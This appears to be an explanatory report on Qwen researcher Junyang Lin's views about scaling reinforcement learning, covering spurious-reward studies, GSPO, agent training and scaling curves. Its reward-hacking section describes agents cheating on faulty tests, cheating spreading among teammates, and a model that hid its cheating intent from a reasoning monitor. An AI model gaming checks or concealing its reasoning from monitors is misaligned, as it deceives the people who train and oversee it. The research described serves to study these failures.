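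They then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, and trained on those with 5 or 10 steps. Correct rewards steadily improved the model until it beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding the worse answers quickly ruined performance. Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards had only helped the model retrieve memorised answers. The leak is well documented, but this experiment does not fully isolate its effect, because long sums with decimal answers differ in kind from competition problems and the reward gave partial credit for near misses.

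Later work has not settled the matter. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to memorisation shortcuts in particular layers of the model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), using training data it describes as free of leaks, argues that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the model's choices are.

The size of the gains is also disputed. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular RL papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results and found that most of the papers had reported them too low. A better prompt or answer format could therefore have produced much of the apparent improvement without training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the original team, gives this some support. It found that an irrelevant prompt alone raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points.

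Neither Shao and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues tested QwQ-32B's own training run. Their main experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model with no cold start. In both studies, models that had already received further training gained little from random rewards. QwQ-32B's RL also began after such training, so a better answer format probably explains little of the rise from 65 to 80. Leaked AIME 2024 questions are harder to rule out. They could have inflated the scores at both ends of Lin's curve, and also the rise between them if RL made the model better at recalling answers.

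RL with correct rewards does seem to produce real gains, even though it changes few of a model's token choices. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO after removing duplicates of the older test problems from the training set. RL raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write the answers, but substituted the RL model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed, about 4% of the time. This recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the base model to open with "Alright", as the RL model did, recovered 35% alone. The base model could evidently carry out most of the steps, but it often made a wrong choice along the way.

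Nathan Lambert, a co-author of *Spurious Rewards*, argues in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that small academic RL runs mostly draw out what a model can already do, while far larger ones may teach it new behaviour. He therefore does not take the paper's results as a case against RL. He guesses that OpenAI used 1 to 3% of o1's total compute for training after pretraining, and 10 to 30% for its successor, o3. Qwen has not published this figure for QwQ-32B, so it is unclear whether Lin's curve shows the smaller or the larger kind of run.

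## How far does Lin think reinforcement learning can be scaled?

Lin thinks RL can be scaled much further, and he has not named a limit. His view of the main obstacle has shifted. In June 2025 he asked for more computing power, but by March 2026 he was writing mostly about training environments and how models learn to cheat in them. Other researchers' experiments support part of this. More RL keeps improving models, but the gains eventually shrink if the method and the kind of task stay the same.

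### The 2025 plan: more compute and longer tasks

In his June 2025 talk, Lin told developers that scaling had so far meant larger models and more pretraining data, and that it now had to mean more compute for RL. He wanted to spend that compute on long tasks with feedback from an environment. For example, a model tidying a computer desktop would choose a file tool, use it, look at the result and reason again before the next step. Each step adds to the text the model has to process, so he also planned to raise the context limit to at least one million tokens for most Qwen models that year, and later to ten million. His evidence that RL improves models was QwQ-32B's rising score on AIME, which tests maths problems rather than tasks like this.

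Lin thought pretraining could still improve, and presented this as a minority opinion. He said there was "still much room" in it because the team had left out some good data and had not cleaned other data well. He said pretraining might one day use RL instead of only predicting the next token, but offered no method for this. He also admitted that RL was hard to apply to deep research, in which a model searches the web and writes a long report.

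### Keeping a long run stable

Extra compute is wasted if training breaks down partway. A month after the talk, *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu et al., 2025) proposed a remedy, GSPO. Lin is the last of its twelve authors. The paper reports that GRPO, the usual method, can make very large models collapse during long runs, often permanently, and that going back to an earlier checkpoint and adjusting the settings did not help.

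They blame the way GRPO reuses rollouts. Developers generate a large batch of attempts, split it into parts and update the model after each part. Zheng and colleagues used four parts. From the second update on, the model is learning from text that an older version of it wrote. GRPO corrects for the difference with a ratio for every token:

token ratio = probability under the current model / probability under the model that wrote it

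This kind of correction works by averaging over many samples, but GRPO has only one sample at each position in a trace, the token the model wrote. According to Zheng and colleagues, the ratio therefore adds noise instead of correcting anything, and the noise builds up over a long trace.

The problem is worst in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. In the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, a single update changed about 10% of the "experts" (blocks of parameters) used for the same text, so token probabilities changed sharply. To work around this, the team had been storing the old model's choice of experts and making the new model reuse it, which required extra memory and communication.

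GSPO replaces the separate token ratios with one ratio for the whole response of T tokens:

response ratio = (ratio 1 × ratio 2 × … × ratio T)^(1/T)

Suppose a wrong attempt is 10,000 tokens long, and one token's probability has risen from 0.05 to 0.50 since the model wrote it, while the others have stayed the same. GRPO pushes that token down with ten times the weight it gives the others. Clipping does not prevent this, because in wrong attempts it sets no upper limit on the ratio of new to old probability. GSPO gives every token the same weight, the 10,000th root of 10, which is about 1.0002.

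GSPO also clips whole responses. In the experiments, the update excluded a correct attempt once its ratio rose above 1.0004, and a wrong one once its ratio fell below 0.9997. GSPO discarded about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO, yet the model learned faster for the same compute. In its blog post on the method, Qwen calls the steady improvement "exactly the scalability we expect from an algorithm". But the team also kept updating the training problems and allowed longer responses, so compute alone may not explain the improvement.

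The method seems sounder than the explanation for it. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) describes a test on the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that compared GSPO with a version that still clipped whole responses but no longer used the response ratio as a weight. The learning curves mostly overlapped. This is not very surprising, since the ratio stays so close to 1 that weighting by it changes little, and most of GSPO's benefit probably comes from the clipping.

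GSPO is still used to train agents. *ACLArena* (2026) adopts it for every stage of training, arguing that token ratios become unstable over long sequences of actions. *HISPO* (2026) objects that GSPO treats the entire trace as one unit. This matters because an agent may search well at the start and make a bad decision at the end. Zheng and colleagues anticipated this problem with a variant of GSPO that lets developers reward some tokens more than others.

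### January 2026: unused room and scarce compute

At the AGI-Next summit in Beijing, the moderator asked Lin about the next paradigm. In the translation in Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026), he answers that RL is still in its early days, that its compute has yet to reach full scale and that infrastructure remains a bottleneck worldwide. Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026) translates his answer more loosely, but there too he says that the field has not fully explored RL and that much of its potential is untapped.

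Lin expects at least one more paradigm after RL, in which models keep learning by themselves. He also wants agents to act more on their own initiative, responding to their surroundings and deciding what to do without a person's prompt. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip industry, suggests instead that RL could be the last paradigm needed before artificial general intelligence.

He raised the safety problem himself. In both translations he worries less about a model saying something wrong than doing something wrong, and his example is an agent that throws a bomb into a conference hall. He compared the task to raising a child, who needs good values as well as abilities. He did not say how a developer would instil those values or check that the model had learned them, but he called this kind of learning an important next step.

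Lin was more cautious about the speed of progress. In ChinaTalk's translation, he says that the technology advances linearly and only feels exponential, because a small improvement in coding can be very valuable to users. This was an impression, not a measurement. He also estimated that the United States has 10 to 100 times as much compute as China, and said that serving customers took up most of his own team's share. His view that RL has unexplored room therefore partly reflects the position of a team that lacked the compute to explore it.

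He saw one advantage in this shortage, because teams with little compute have to improve their algorithms and infrastructure together. GSPO, for example, removed the need to store and reuse the choice of experts, and it may let developers skip recalculating the probability of every token.

### Why agents are harder to train

In his March 2026 essay, Lin writes that RL scales when feedback is "deterministic, stable, and scalable". Automatic checks of maths and code meet that standard far better than human ratings do. Even with good feedback, the developer has to generate rollouts in bulk, check them quickly and keep the updates stable, which Lin calls a systems problem.

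Agentic thinking makes that problem harder. Lin sees very long, isolated reasoning as an attempt to make up for a lack of interaction by writing more text. He argues that even on a very difficult maths problem, an advanced system should be free to search, run simulations and test its ideas. It then has to learn when to stop thinking and act, which tool to use and how to change its plan after a failure. Training also has to include tools such as browsers, terminals and search engines.

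Lin's example is a coding agent that must run its code against live tests. Suppose, for illustration, that it spends two minutes writing and six minutes waiting for results. The processors that generate its text are then idle three quarters of the time, unless they have other work. The processors that update the weights also wait, because they need finished attempts with a reward. Slower tools make this worse, and Lin warns that experiments become painfully slow long before the model reaches the intended ability.

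Lin proposes separating generation from training more cleanly, so that neither has to wait for the other. Tang Jie, chief scientist of the rival Chinese company Zhipu, described a similar solution at the January summit. According to Wallstreetcn, Zhipu could not fit RL tasks of very different lengths into one schedule, so it built a system that runs them in parallel. But the model may go through several updates while a slow attempt is still running. The finished attempt then comes from an even older version of the model, which increases the mismatch that GSPO is supposed to handle.

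Faster infrastructure cannot make up for a bad environment. If a test fails at random, training penalizes correct code. If a simulated office is much tidier than a real one, the agent learns habits that fail in real offices. If every task is too easy, it learns nothing. Lin therefore thinks developers should now care about environments as much as they once cared about the variety of their training data. His requirements include realism, a good range of difficulty, rich feedback and resistance to exploits. He notes that building environments is starting to become a business of its own.

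### Reward hacking

Lin calls reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the intended task, the hardest challenge in training agents. A model with a search engine may learn to look up the answers to its training problems. A coding agent may misuse logs or find "future information" in a repository, such as the fix that human programmers later made to the bug it is supposed to repair. Such a leak, Lin writes, can make a model "look superhuman while actually training it to cheat". The developer would see the reward rise and might take this as proof that RL was scaling well.

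Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested how easily agents cheat when a check is faulty. The agents received programming problems with one wrong test, which they could pass only by breaking an explicit rule. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the fault. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams told that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. When Vaid gave the same sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who did not get it.

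Cheating then spread. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the shared record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer caught all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one labeled as rejected. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 cheated after one warning and 2 after two.

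This supports Lin's concern about weak checks but does not test his claim about training. Vaid's agents had fixed weights, so they could not learn to cheat through RL, and Vaid did not compare agents with more and fewer tools. On training, Vaid cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, who added a monitor of the model's reasoning to the reward. Under strong optimisation, the model kept cheating and wrote reasoning that hid its intention.

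Vaid's results are more awkward for another of Lin's predictions, that much of the intelligence of future systems will come from organising several agents, with one planning and others carrying out specialised tasks. Such agents need to see each other's work, which is how the cheating spread. But the spread is not inevitable. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Cheating also largely failed to carry over when a fresh agent took on a new problem with only its predecessor's notes. In that situation 39% cheated, compared with 32% without earlier exposure to a cheat.

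### Does more RL keep paying off?

Even real gains from RL may be limited. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RL on maths, code and visual problems. Each model had one or more attempts at a problem, which counted as solved if any attempt was right. The RL models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and often overtook them when both had many.

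A base model that solves a problem in only 2% of its attempts has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256. RL can raise that 2% to 80% without teaching the model to solve anything new. It may also stop the model from trying rarer approaches that would have solved other problems. This fits the finding by Zhang and colleagues that RL changed only about 4% of a model's token choices. If RL mostly works this way, Lin has a good reason to keep investing in pretraining, because a better base model gives RL more correct solutions to reinforce. Users still benefit from RL because they usually want one answer and have no automatic way to pick the right one out of 256.

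*ProRL* (2025), by Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia, is the main counterexample. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mixture of maths, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the starting model had failed in every attempt, which suggests that long, varied training can add new abilities, at least in a small model. The improvement was greatest where the starting model was weakest. On some maths tests where it was already strong, RL added little or even reduced the number of problems the model could solve given many attempts, much as Yue and colleagues had found.

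Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) studied the shape of the gains in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour) and found that scores on held-out problems follow an S-shaped curve:

score = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (midpoint / compute)^steepness)

The midpoint is the amount of compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain. With made-up values of 20% for the start, 60% for the ceiling, 10,000 GPU-hours for the midpoint and 1 for the steepness, the score is 33% after 5,000 GPU-hours, 40% after 10,000, 47% after 20,000, 52% after 40,000 and 56% after 80,000. The first two doublings add almost seven points each and the last adds less than four. Anyone who stopped at 20,000 GPU-hours would see steady progress and no sign of a ceiling, which is a reason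 for caution about the rising curves that Lin and the Qwen team have shown.

Khatri and colleagues found that larger models, longer traces and some changes to the training method raise the ceiling, while other changes to the method only make a model reach it sooner. GSPO, which weights whole responses, reached a higher ceiling than DAPO, a variant of GRPO. CISPO also did, although it weights tokens separately, so the higher ceiling doesn't require whole-response weighting. These experiments mostly used maths problems, and the curves may look different for agents that use tools.

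Raising accuracy through RL also takes a lot of compute. In the charts that OpenAI published with o1, each tenfold increase in RL compute raised the AIME score by about half as much as a tenfold increase in test-time compute. If 100 times as much thinking takes a model from 20% to 80%, the same gain from RL would need about 10,000 times as much training, provided the trend held that far. However, the training only has to be done once, whereas longer thinking uses extra compute for every answer.

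At the January summit, Tang was less hopeful than Lin. In ChinaTalk's translation, he said that "continuing aggressive RL still has returns, but not that much". He gave no figures, and he was arguing for a new paradigm that he hoped Zhipu would lead. Both men could be right, because a laboratory that has trained on maths and code for a year may have made most of the gains available there, while RL on long tasks with tools may still have far to go. According to Wallstreetcn, Tang also warned that tasks with automatic checks are running out, and that people still have to judge things like whether a web page looks good. If so, a laboratory could have plenty of compute for RL but too few reliable tasks to use it on.
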